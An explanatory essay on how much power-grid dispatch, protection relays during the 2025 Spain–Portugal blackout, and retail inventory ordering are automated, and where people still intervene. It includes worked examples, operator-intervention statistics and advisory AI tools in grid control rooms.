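Engineers divide the work by speed. The fastest layer is in the power stations themselves. Sawant, Dey and colleagues, in *Integrated Real-time Economic Dispatch and Optimal Automatic Generation Control*, describe this primary control as a simple feedback rule, by which a generator raises its output in proportion to the drop in frequency. It responds within seconds and needs no instruction from a control room, but it only halts the drop and does not bring the frequency all the way back. (Protective switches, which disconnect equipment to save it from damage, are separate from these layers and can act faster, as they did in the 2025 blackout of Spain and Portugal.)

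The second layer, automatic generation control, runs on the control room's computers. Every few seconds it sends new targets to some of the generators until the frequency is back to normal. In the usual design, each plant takes a fixed share of any correction. In simplified form, its target is

$$p_{ref} = p^* + \alpha\,(z - P^*)$$

where p* is the output that the latest dispatch gave the plant, P* is the total for all plants, z is a running estimate of actual demand and α is the plant's share. Suppose the dispatch planned for 150 MW and demand turns out to be 156. Two plants with equal shares each add 3 MW, even if one of them burns fuel that costs twice as much.

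The third layer, economic dispatch, does take cost into account. About every five minutes, it calculates how much each running plant should produce to meet forecast demand at the lowest cost. Automatic generation control then corrects for forecast errors.

The slowest layer is commitment, which decides which plants will run, hours or a day ahead. According to PJM (2025), the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, bidding for the next day closes at 11:00 and the results come out at about 13:30. PJM then repeats the selection with newer forecasts, and another program with a two-hour horizon recommends further plants to start. Each plant is either on or off, so twenty plants allow about a million combinations for a single hour. Commitment is harder to reverse than dispatch because some plants need hours to start and then have to run for a minimum time.

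### The dispatch problem

Economic dispatch is the work of an optimiser. The simplest version of its problem is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i c_i\,p_i$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_i p_i = D, \qquad p_i^{min} \le p_i \le p_i^{max}, \qquad |f_k| \le F_k$$

where p_i is the output of plant i, c_i is the price its owner asks per megawatt-hour, D is the forecast demand, f_k is the flow on line k and F_k is the most that line can carry. Chen (2024), in *Overview of Electricity Market Operation*, adds that plants can change their output only so fast and that some capacity has to stay in reserve. The calculation produces prices as well as outputs. The price at each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there, so it can differ between two ends of the same line.

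Suppose plant A offers 100 MW at $20 and plant B offers 100 MW at $40. B is in the city where all the customers are, and A is at the far end of a transmission line. The city needs 150 MW.

| Situation | Output of A | Output of B | Cost per hour | Price at A | Price in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the line | 100 MW | 50 MW | $4,000 | $40 | $40 |
| Line limited to 80 MW | 80 MW | 70 MW | $4,400 | $20 | $40 |
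| Same limit, 20 MW added to the forecast | 80 MW | 90 MW | $5,200 | $20 | $40 |

With no limit on the line, A runs at full output because it is cheaper, and B supplies the rest. One more megawatt anywhere would have to come from B, so the price is $40 at both ends. If the line can carry only 80 MW, A has 20 MW that it cannot deliver to the city. A could still use that capacity to supply one more megawatt on its own side of the line, so the price there falls to $20, but one more megawatt in the city still costs $40.

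In the third row, an operator expects demand to exceed the forecast and raises it by 20 MW. The software assigns the extra 20 MW to B because A's line is full. Prices stay the same because B still has capacity to spare. But if B had offered only 80 MW and a third plant in the city had offered power at $100, the same 20 MW would have raised the city's price from $40 to $100.

If the operator is right, the extra power is available when people need it. If demand stays at 150 MW, the plants produce too much and automatic generation control has to reduce their output. If they share the reduction equally, A falls to 70 MW and B to 80 MW. That costs $4,600 an hour, $200 more than the best solution, because the correction cuts the cheap plant's output as much as the expensive one's.

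A real dispatch also has to start from where each plant will be in a few minutes. PJM splits its look-ahead of up to ten minutes into two steps. For example, a plant might be producing 60 MW, with an earlier instruction to reach 80 MW and a maximum rate of change of 2 MW a minute. It can rise only to 70 MW in the first five minutes, so the software uses 70 MW as the starting point for the second step. From there the plant can reach anything from 60 to 80 MW in the next five minutes, and the optimiser sets its new target within that range.

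### How PJM's dispatchers steer the result

People can influence dispatch most easily through the forecast. PJM's *SCED Case Input Bias* (2020), a set of slides on its dispatch software, calls an adjustment to the forecast a bias. The dispatcher enters the bias in megawatts, and the software spreads it over the whole region. Staff can also change the load forecast itself, the limits on lines and the operating data of generators.

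In 2020 the software computed three solutions for each dispatch, for a base case, lower demand and higher demand. The dispatcher approved one by pressing a button marked minus, zero or plus. PJM told dispatchers to approve a solution every five minutes, choosing the one that would keep the region in balance while watching for overloaded lines. This is close to level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer narrows the options to a few, but here the dispatcher also supplied the numbers that made the options differ.

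PJM counted 9,416 of these cases in May 2020. That is slightly more than one for each of the month's 8,928 five-minute intervals. The slides number the solutions without naming them, but the averages make it fairly clear which is which:

| Solution | Cases | Share | Average adjustment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus | 2,439 | 26% | −691 MW | −2,600 to +1,200 MW |
| Base | 4,831 | 51% | −186 MW | −2,500 to +1,500 MW |
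| Plus | 2,146 | 23% | +325 MW | −1,500 to +2,000 MW |

The base cases also carried adjustments, averaging −186 MW and reaching −2,500 MW in one case, so the 51 percent figure is not the share of the time that people left the software alone. The base case used whatever adjustment the dispatcher had already entered, and the other buttons moved up or down from there. The figures do not include the number of cases with no adjustment, but some adjustments were much larger than the 1,000 MW in either direction that PJM recommended for normal operations.

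Dispatchers separately adjusted the program that looks two hours ahead. These adjustments averaged +207 MW in the same month, while those to the five-minute dispatch averaged −200 MW. PJM generally advised keeping the two in the same range. The slides give no reason for the difference, but perhaps dispatchers wanted spare plants available without having them produce too much. Adjusting the two-hour program has longer-lasting effects, because a large positive adjustment will probably lead it to recommend starting gas turbines, which by default then run for at least two hours.

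One month is a small sample, and this one was unusual because lockdowns in the first spring of the Covid pandemic had changed when and where people used electricity. That may have made the forecasts worse than normal.

The basic arrangement was still in place five years later. Under the manual that took effect in October 2025, PJM dispatchers enter different adjustments, the software computes "multiple solutions" from them, and only approved solutions go out to generators. The manual does not link these solutions to three buttons. If dispatchers approve nothing, for example because a generator has just failed or the input data are wrong, the previous instructions stay in force. In rare cases they approve a second solution for the same five minutes. A related program, which assigns plants to automatic generation control, now runs half an hour ahead instead of an hour.

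### Direct orders and blocked instructions in California

California's grid operator runs one market every fifteen minutes and another every five. Its staff can adjust the forecasts, as PJM's do, and can also order a particular plant to run or block an instruction before it goes out. The operator's market monitors count all three kinds of intervention.

Direct orders from grid operators to power plants are rare. They accounted for 0.41 percent of the electricity California ISO's customers used in 2025, up from 0.34 percent in 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Plants that operators had started or kept on at minimum output supplied 59 percent of this energy. Another 28 percent came from orders to produce power that the market would probably have bought anyway. Excluding that 28 percent, direct orders accounted for about 0.3 percent of the electricity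 customers used.

Some of the remaining orders were not corrections of the software either. The last 13 percent were orders to produce power at prices above the market's, and the main reason operators logged for them was testing new plants, which had not yet begun to submit offers. Many of the orders to start plants were for voltage support, because the grid needs the right voltage in each area as well as enough power overall.

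California ISO's operators have to log a reason for every direct order, and the company reports these orders each month to the federal energy regulator. Its *Exceptional Dispatch Report* (2024) covers January 2024 and lists a planned transmission outage as the reason in sixty entries. Another entry records a twenty-minute order in the San Diego area, issued because the software's model of the transmission network was incomplete or inaccurate.

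Operators give another kind of order because the software plans only one day at a time. It may shut down a plant at midnight even though the plant is needed the next day and must stay off for 24 hours once it stops. An operator looking at both days orders the plant to keep running. In such a case, the optimiser correctly found the cheapest plan for the only day it was given.

Operators' adjustments to the forecast are much larger than these direct orders would suggest. Between six and seven in the evening, when solar power fades and people are coming home, operators added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast in the fifteen-minute market in 2025 and about 430 MW in the five-minute market. The evening figure was about 400 MW lower than in the two previous years, but the largest average morning adjustment rose from about 70 MW to 770 MW. California ISO says operators adjust the forecast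 to allow for errors in the model and to have more plants ready to increase output quickly. The gap between the adjustments in the two markets contributes to higher prices in the fifteen-minute market.

Such software does not seem to require adjustments on this scale. The same market covers other grid operators across the western United States, and the monitors call California's fifteen-minute adjustments an outlier among them in size and frequency. The company says it has made it a priority to intervene less.

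Operators override the software most directly by blocking its instructions. They blocked 12 percent more instructions to start, stop or reconfigure plants in 2025 than in 2024. About 63 percent of the blocked instructions were orders to shut a plant down, compared with 76 percent the year before. Most blocks therefore kept a plant running that the software would have shut down. This is understandable, since wasting money on an unneeded plant is a smaller risk than a shortage.

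Operators can also reject the entire result for a five-minute interval, including prices, and did so about 33 percent more often than in 2024. The absolute numbers appear only in charts, whose scales end at 30 blocked instructions a day and 90 blocked intervals a quarter. A quarter has about 26,000 five-minute intervals, so operators rejected well under 1 percent of them.

Operators block the software's dispatch mostly for mundane reasons. A faulty meter reading may lead it to start a plant nobody needs. The software also handles pumped storage plants badly, because its model leaves out some of the ways they operate. These plants pump water uphill when power is cheap and release it through turbines later. The software can also reject its own solution automatically if demand appears to fall by half in one interval, but somebody had to foresee that kind of error and choose the threshold.

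### Why so little of the energy is manual

The figures of 0.41 percent and 1,400 MW every evening are both accurate but measure different things, so the first can suggest that people hardly intervene and the second that they intervene all the time.

The first figure counts only the energy that people order from a particular plant. When an operator changes the forecast, the software recalculates everything, and the resulting output counts as the software's. In the example with two plants, the operator's 20 MW adjustment raised B's output from 70 to 90 MW, but none of that counted as manual energy. A large adjustment to the forecast can shift many plants at once without raising the 0.41 percent.

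Operators have good reasons to change the forecast rather than order a plant to run. To give an order, they have to choose the plant, check that the lines can carry its power and log a reason. The order may also mean paying the owner more than the market price, and such payments came to about $8.4 million in California in 2025. If operators change the forecast, the optimiser chooses the cheapest plants and keeps power flows within the lines' limits. Operators seem to use direct orders mainly for problems the software cannot represent, such as voltage or a plant's schedule for tomorrow, and to change the forecast when they think the software is solving the right problem with the wrong numbers.

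A low share of manual energy is therefore weak evidence of autonomy. A better measure would compare the dispatch that operators approved with the one the software would have produced from the original inputs. In the example, that difference is 20 MW, or about 13 percent of demand. The published figures don't allow this calculation for PJM or California.

Future designs might reduce dispatchers' influence. Sawant and colleagues propose replacing the demand forecast used in dispatch with the running estimate of demand from automatic generation control. In a simulation of a 14-node network, their design settled on the cheapest solution, while the usual design stayed away from it for as long as the forecast was wrong. Their design can briefly push plants past their limits, and the team has yet to extend it to several connected regions. If grid operators adopted it, dispatchers would have no short-term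 forecast to adjust and would need another way to tell the software about a heat wave or storm an hour away.

### Machine learning and language models in the control room

The dispatch software described so far solves equations that engineers wrote and does not learn from data. Most people in the industry would call it optimisation rather than AI. Grid operators have been adding machine learning around it, mainly for prediction.

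ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the AI and machine-learning tools the Texas grid operator was using by August 2025. Two of them forecast how much charge the state's batteries will have left and how much power large flexible customers will draw, up to a week ahead. They average the predictions of several models and use a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff use the results to analyse problems in the market.

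A third tool, still in development, is meant to find wrong prices. ERCOT found that most of them came from faulty data entering the dispatch software. The existing check follows fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Using language models, for instance to search operating procedures or suggest actions in an emergency, was only a future possibility.

California has gone further with language models. Owners of plants and lines ask permission to take equipment out of service, and someone has to check that the grid can run without it. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a group of language-model agents now does the first review. Every night the agents go through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, compare them with past cases and flag anomalies. Analysts take roughly 40 hours to review the requests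 for one day of outages. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority.

Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that sells the system, so the account is favourable. It gives the agents' speed but not the number of problems they miss. The number missed matters more, because reviewers may look less closely at a request the agents have passed. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, someone involved described the aim as finding, say, the three most important documents among 200 outages. If nobody looks at the rest, software that picks those three has made much of the decision, as Johnson and colleagues' objection to the scales implies.

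OATI calls some of these agents autonomous, meaning that an event can trigger them without a person asking and that they combine analysis, monitoring and advice. This is a much weaker sense of the word than ISO/IEC's, and the agents still only advise. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written at the pilot stage, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan likewise promised that California ISO's operators would keep the final decision. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, a summary of a magazine report, raised the possibility that the tool would eventually trigger decisions to reroute power in real time, but Khuhro's account from August 2026 does not describe it doing so.

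Other projects are further from daily use. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is testing tools from Amazon in its own control centre. In the design its researchers described to Khuhro's panel, a language model chooses which calculations to run, and ordinary engineering software runs them and checks any action the model recommends. This should help with language models' tendency to invent data, but not with a poor choice of calculation.

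Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, according to AZoM. One of the laboratory's researchers said in the same article that people cannot work at the speed of data centres, so automated tools and decision support are necessary. But the tools he described help a person make an informed decision, which takes longer than milliseconds, so the automatic layers still have to handle changes that fast.

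*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm-analysis model that runs on the control centre's own computers. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US government funding for more tools to support operators. However, RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports simulations in which the grid's performance declined as more operators had AI.

None of these grid operators or vendors describes a language model that sends commands to power stations. The commands come from an older kind of program that follows equations and does not learn. A learned model can still affect commands indirectly by supplying a forecast to the dispatch software. An error in that forecast changes plants' output just as a dispatcher's 20 MW adjustment does, and nobody has to approve the forecast separately.

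### The five questions applied to dispatch

Dispatch is automated but not autonomous by ISO/IEC's definition, because people set the goal and the software cannot change it. PJM's rules require its software to minimise production cost, and plant owners supply most of the prices. The software cannot put low emissions ahead of low cost on its own. A dispatcher cannot simply decide to do so either, because grid operators have their own legal duties.

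People also set the method in advance. Nobody wrote down what each plant should do at 18:35 on a hot Tuesday, but the equations determine it once the inputs are known. To apply the test from *Discovering Agents*, suppose a plant began lowering its output whenever the software instructed it to raise it. The next calculation would start from the plant's measured output, so it would reflect the drop. But the software would keep instructing the plant to raise its output, because nothing in the equations revises the assumption about how plants respond, and an engineer would have to change it.

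ERCOT alone manages about 1,250 generating units, and its dispatch software has to find a solution for any combination of demand, prices and line limits. But the software sets only output levels and reserve assignments, along with the prices that follow from them. People take over when a situation falls outside the model, such as a voltage problem or an outage that nobody entered.

Whether people can see and correct the software in time depends on the layer of control. They can't do so for a generator's own response, and they have little chance with automatic generation control, where they can change the settings but not the individual commands. In dispatch they have about five minutes, which PJM's dispatchers use to approve a solution. Arthur's definition sets a low bar for autonomy and would count automatic generation control as autonomous, but not PJM's dispatch, because the dispatchers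 are directly involved in running the system.

Bainbridge thought people could not judge a computer that makes better decisions than they do. Dispatchers are somewhat better off than the operators she described, because they have an independent check on part of the result. If supply and demand do not match, the grid's frequency changes within seconds, whatever the software has calculated. Cost has no such signal, so a dispatcher cannot tell by looking whether a solution is the cheapest. The Texas pricing errors show that a mistake that does not cause an outage can last more than six months.

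The layers also differ in how long they could run without people. Generators would keep responding to frequency, and automatic generation control would keep correcting imbalances, until the plants it controls could adjust no further. PJM's dispatch needs someone to approve it. Without approval, the last instructions stay in force while demand changes, which might not matter much at three in the morning but would soon matter in the evening. Under PJM's rules, the real-time market counts as suspended if the dispatch software cannot produce dispatch rates for seven five-minute intervals within an hour.

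## Automatic protection in the blackout of Spain and Portugal

The equipment that protects power stations from damage acts in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, whereas PJM's dispatchers have about five minutes to approve a solution. On 28 April 2025 such equipment disconnected one group of Spanish power stations after another, and at 12:33 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

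ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026, which it summarised in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The Spanish government's own inquiry, Committee 28-A, published its findings in June 2025 as *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

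### Why voltage rises

The danger that day was high voltage. Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing any work. Voltage rises where equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Heavily loaded transmission lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded ones supply it, so voltage tends to be high when demand is low and many lines are connected.

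Spain had three main ways to hold voltage down. Large conventional power stations were supposed to absorb more reactive power as voltage rose. Control-room staff could connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb a fixed amount when switched on. Wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, but in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the limit in Spanish rules, a solar plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power), and at 50 MW it absorbs about 10. If such a plant cuts its output when voltage is already high, it absorbs less reactive power, which pushes voltage higher. Committee 28-A noted that renewable plants had been technically able to respond to voltage for years, but that regulations neither required nor allowed it.

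### Half an hour of manual control

At 12:03, voltage and frequency across the peninsula began to swing up and down about 0.6 times a second. The committee linked the swings to one solar plant in Badajoz, whose output was oscillating while the output of its neighbours stayed flat. At 12:19, a slower swing followed, in which Spain and Portugal moved against the centre of the European grid.

Staff at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, dealt with both swings by hand, choosing measures from a protocol agreed with their French counterparts. They connected seven transmission lines, reduced exports to France in two steps, and set a direct-current link to France to send a constant 1,000 MW. Each swing died away within about five minutes. But the extra lines and lower exports left the grid more lightly loaded, which pushed voltage up.

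The swings had also caused brief dips in voltage, so staff had disconnected eight reactors. When voltage rose after the second swing, staff connected five between 12:26 and 12:28. They had meanwhile asked power stations in the south how soon one could start up to help control voltage. The fastest needed an hour and a half, and staff scheduled it for 14:00.

### How a protection relay works

A protection relay measures a quantity such as voltage and opens a switch if the reading stays beyond a threshold for a set time. Opening the switch is called a trip. For high voltage, the rule is

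$$\text{trip if } V > V_{set} \text{ for at least } t_{set}$$

Engineers choose the threshold and the delay in advance. With a delay of one second, a plant stays connected through a 0.3-second spike that would disconnect it if there were no delay. A longer delay lets harmless spikes pass but exposes the equipment to more stress if the high voltage persists.

The first large trip happened near Granada, at a transformer that carried 355 MW from several wind and solar plants on a 220 kV network into the 400 kV grid. The relay received a reading 2,000 times smaller than the real voltage, and its threshold was 70 volts for each of the three phases. The equivalent voltage between phases is

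$$70 \text{ V} \times 2{,}000 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 242.5 \text{ kV}$$

or about 110 percent of normal. At 12:32:57 the reading reached 70.14 volts and the relay tripped. The owner told the committee that the relay had the correct settings and had worked properly.

*Six months after the Iberian blackout*, Modern Power Systems' account of the panel's factual report, gives the grid-side voltage as only 417.9 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. At the transformer's nominal ratio, that corresponds to about 230 kV on the other side, well short of the threshold. The committee suggested that the transformer's adjustable ratio had not kept up with the fast rise in voltage, but the owner had no exact record of the ratio. Other recordings from the site showed at most 108 percent of normal voltage, which would mean that the relay tripped early. The relay also seemed to have no delay, although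 the plants behind it were required to withstand brief high voltage. It may therefore have exactly followed settings that broke the rules.

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, that absorption stopped and the lines that had carried their power became lightly loaded, so voltage rose elsewhere. A relay protects the equipment at its own location and does not measure the effect on other plants. Each trip could therefore correctly protect local equipment and still push other plants closer to their trip thresholds.

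### The collapse

The rise had begun at 12:32:00, when voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, partly because of schedule changes, and many small solar and wind units disconnected. At one substation, voltage climbed from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. The investigators' times for what followed are:

| Time | Event | Control |
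|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada transformer trips; 355 MW lost | Automatic |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect; 727 MW lost | Automatic |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect; 928 MW lost | Automatic |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the European grid | None |
| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | Emergency scheme disconnects pumps and customers | Automatic |
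| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France open | Automatic |
| 12:33:24 | Direct-current link to France stops | Automatic |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage in mainland Spain reaches zero | None |

Spain's voltage was above 110 percent of normal for 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report. The European scale for grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

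The emergency scheme worked as intended, but its designers had built it for power shortages, not rising voltage. When generation falls short and frequency drops, it disconnects customers in six steps, from 49 down to 48 cycles per second. In the blackout, frequency fell through all six thresholds in about a second and a half. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, and the committee thought this had probably raised voltage further.

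The direct-current link likewise kept sending power to France while Spain was running short, because staff had fixed its flow at 12:11. In its usual mode, the link would have adjusted the flow, and Spain might have had up to 3,000 MW more. The committee doubted that this would have prevented the blackout, since high voltage would have kept disconnecting power stations.

### What people could have done in time

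Nobody could have intervened in the last twelve seconds. It is less clear whether staff could have done so in the minute before the Granada trip, because reactors with about 42 percent of Spain's reactor capacity were still disconnected at 12:32. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that staff could not have connected them by hand in time. Their earlier pace supports this, since they had taken roughly two minutes to connect five reactors. At that rate they could have connected about two in the 57 seconds available, and only if they had started at once. They had little reason to do so because voltage had been falling just before.

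People had more influence earlier. On the evening of 27 April, a power station scheduled to control voltage in the south-west broke down, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement for the middle of the next day. That left eleven thermal stations required to regulate voltage, the fewest on any day of 2025 up to then. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the European grid. In *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the UK Energy Research Centre also rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

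The grid collapsed in 90 seconds, but restoring it took more than fifteen hours and depended heavily on people. Voltage from France reached the Basque Country at 12:44, and Morocco began to help at 13:04. Staff built up separate islands of working grid around these connections and some hydroelectric plants, then joined the islands. Several attempts to start an area without outside power failed. Some substations did not respond to remote control, so distribution companies had to send crews. Portugal's grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

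### The dispute over blame

The investigators agree that Spain could not absorb enough reactive power in time. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause and had no mandate to assign liability. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, though *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists a Red Eléctrica representative among its members.

In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica blamed the power stations, arguing that some had disconnected incorrectly and that others had failed to absorb the reactive power the rules required. It defended its own planning, which had assumed that every station would comply. The Energy Institute reports that Aelec, the association of Spanish power companies, disputed these conclusions and blamed Red Eléctrica.

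The government held both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power plants responsible. In La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025), the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that voltage control was insufficient because Red Eléctrica had scheduled too little, because the scheduled plants had not provided it as required, or both. She described only some of the disconnections as improper.

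There is good evidence that some power stations did not control voltage properly. The committee found that the reactive power of one thermal plant in the south was unrelated to grid voltage that morning. Six days earlier, a plant had absorbed more than three times as much reactive power as it did at 12:32 on the day of the blackout, so it was evidently capable of absorbing more. The panel also found that several large generators had met their targets less than 75 percent of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly generators had to respond, and a plant that missed its target lost no money.

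The records don't fully support Red Eléctrica's claim about incorrect trips. At one Badajoz site, the committee had no reading from the last six seconds before the trip. At another, voltage had reached 443 kV, above the permitted limit. Some owners had no fault records, according to pv magazine, and the panel could not establish why certain plants disconnected. The research institute EPRI found that high voltage had often disconnected plants and customers in Spain before, and called this a symptom of a systemic problem. This history makes it harder to treat the trips of 28 April as isolated faults by plant owners.

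### More automation as the remedy

The panel's main recommendations would expand automatic control. It wants the reactors to be controlled automatically, renewable plants to respond to voltage instead of absorbing reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, and emergency schemes to react to fast changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency. Spain had already begun to change its rules, revising them in June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control voltage, according to pv Europe's *Insufficient voltage control decisive Iberian blackout*.

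Other recommendations concern the limits that people set. Spain let its grid run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel wants Spain to keep to the European maximum of 420 kV, which would restore a margin between normal operation and disconnection. It also asks grid operators to check the settings of protection relays and to investigate every unexpected trip, even harmless ones. These recommendations are voluntary.

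### Speed and discretion

The relays acted without human approval and too fast for anyone to stop them. They were autonomous by Arthur's wording, and they belong at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But they had no discretion, which is the freedom to choose between actions after weighing circumstances that no rule had settled beforehand. A relay compares one reading with one threshold and can take only one action. A household fuse also acts too fast for anyone to overrule, and few people would call it autonomous.

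The emergency scheme shows the same lack of discretion on a larger scale. Because its rule depended on frequency alone, it went through all six steps even though they were probably raising the voltage. It would fail the test in *Discovering Agents* because its rule did not change when its actions had a different effect.

People controlled the relays by choosing their thresholds and delays long before the blackout. They could not stop an individual trip in time, but they could have changed the rule behind it on any earlier working day. The control-room staff, by contrast, could choose how to respond at 12:32 but did not have time to do it.

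Giving relays discretion would be difficult. A relay would need readings from many other plants within a fraction of a second to balance what the grid needs against the safety of its own transformer. Somebody would also have to decide in advance how much damage to one owner's equipment was acceptable to keep the power on for everyone else.

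## Inventory control and automatic purchasing

Purchase orders, unlike protection relays, leave people time to intervene. Goods ordered today may take a week or a month to arrive, so somebody could check almost any order before it mattered. Checking them all is difficult because there are so many. A large online retailer has to decide every few days how much of each product to buy for each warehouse, which can mean more than a million decisions a week.

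### From forecast to purchase order

Ordering software forecasts demand, applies a reorder rule that turns the forecast into a quantity, and then sends the supplier a purchase order or passes a draft to a buyer for approval. A common reorder rule is to order up to a target. The software works out how much stock the shop should have, subtracts what is in the warehouse or already on its way, and orders the difference. The target is

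$$S = \mu L + z\,\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

where μ is average weekly demand, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies from week to week) and L is the lead time, the number of weeks between order and delivery. The number z depends on the service level, which is the chance of getting through the lead time without running out. For 95 percent, z is 1.645 if demand follows a bell curve.

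Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and delivery takes four weeks. Then

$$S = 100 \times 4 + 1.645 \times 30 \times \sqrt{4} \approx 499$$

The shop expects to sell 400 units before the delivery arrives and adds a safety margin of 99, so its target is 499. If it has 180 units on the shelves and 200 on order, the software orders 119 more. The margin grows with the square root of the lead time because weeks of high and low sales partly cancel out. If the shop checks its stock only once a week, each order has to last a week longer, and the target rises to about 610.

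The service level follows from two costs. Raising the target by one unit avoids the cost of a shortage, b, if demand turns out high, and adds the cost of a surplus, h, if it doesn't. It pays to keep raising the target until the two balance, which happens when

$$\text{service level} = \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If a missed sale costs $9.50 and a leftover unit costs 50 cents, the best service level is 95 percent. If a missed sale costs $4.50 instead, the best service level is 90 percent and the stock target falls from 499 to 477 units. The software calculates these figures, but a person has to supply the cost of a missed sale.

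That figure is hard to estimate, partly because a shop that has run out cannot see how many people would have bought. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba therefore uses other measures, penalising the share of days that end out of stock and the average time a unit spends in the warehouse. In one test, a 1 percent drop in the out-of-stock share counted as much as a reduction of about two days in average warehouse time. The company's business targets determine these weights.

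### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to negotiate prices with brands and decide how much to buy and where to store it. Executives began to ask in 2012 whether people needed to do this, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that year as director of machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what the company had done with people in charge.

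At first, the ordering tools showed managers the forecasts as suggestions. In 2015 the project took the name Hands off the Wheel, and managers were expected to let the system act. Executives set targets for the share of decisions that staff should leave to the system, and some manual changes needed a senior manager's approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this was roughly a move from level 4, where the computer suggests one option, to level 7 or higher.

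The scale does not capture who had to justify a decision. In the early years, a manager who heard about a brand's coming advertising campaign could easily increase the order, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. Later, managers had to give reasons for overriding the software, and the pressure to automate made them reluctant to do it. Both accounts rely heavily on former employees, and neither says how many overrides there were. Even a very low number would be weak evidence of the software's quality, because managers had been told to leave it alone.

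People still had to find some of its mistakes. When the forecast for white socks went badly wrong, Herbrich ordered a review of the data, TheWrap reports. Amazon's catalogue had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings, and the forecast recovered after staff standardised them.

### From formulas to learned policies

Amazon's system still handled forecasting and ordering as separate steps when Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) wrote *Deep Inventory Management*. To combine the steps, they trained a neural network to choose an order quantity directly from a product's history. Such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The same network serves every product, and its inputs are past demand, page views, prices, costs, stock and earlier orders.

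One reason to abandon the formula is that its usual justification assumes customers will wait when a product runs out. Surveys the team cites found that only 15 to 23 percent would. When customers buy elsewhere instead and delivery times vary, ordering up to a target is no longer the best rule.

The network learned by replaying old sales data. The team assumed that Amazon's orders had no effect on demand, prices or delivery times, so the software could rerun a past year with different orders and calculate what would have happened. The software first had to estimate the sales Amazon had missed when products were out of stock. Suppose a product sold 50 units from 1,000 page views while in stock and got another 400 views after it ran out. At the same 5 percent rate, those visitors would have bought 20 more, so the software would record a demand of 70.

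The objective was to maximize profit, calculated as revenue minus the cost of purchases, with later sums counting for less. Because the rules for how stock and cash change are known exactly, the software could calculate how a small change to any of the network's internal settings would have changed the profit, and adjust all of them to increase it.

The team trained the network on 104 weeks of data and tested it on 19 later weeks, using a sample of 80,000 products. They compared each policy's profit with that of an imaginary buyer who knew the future. Starting from the stock the standard formula would have left, the learned policy earned 79 percent of that profit and the formula earned 65 percent. A version of the formula adjusted for long delivery times earned 74 percent, so it achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement without a neural network.

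A live trial then randomly assigned 10,000 products to the learned policy or the existing system. Over 26 weeks, products under the learned policy had about 12 percent less stock (plus or minus 6 points), with no detectable change in revenue.

### What large retailers run now

Amazon has since moved towards deciding how much to buy for each warehouse, instead of one quantity for a whole country. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned policies are already used to set order quantities, but does not give their share of Amazon's purchases. It illustrates the new problem with ten units stored in New York and none in Los Angeles. If four customers in Los Angeles each order one, all four units have to cross the country. Storing five units in each city would avoid that, but Amazon's records contain little evidence about arrangements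 it has never tried. The researchers are therefore training another model to predict which warehouse will ship each order and at what cost.

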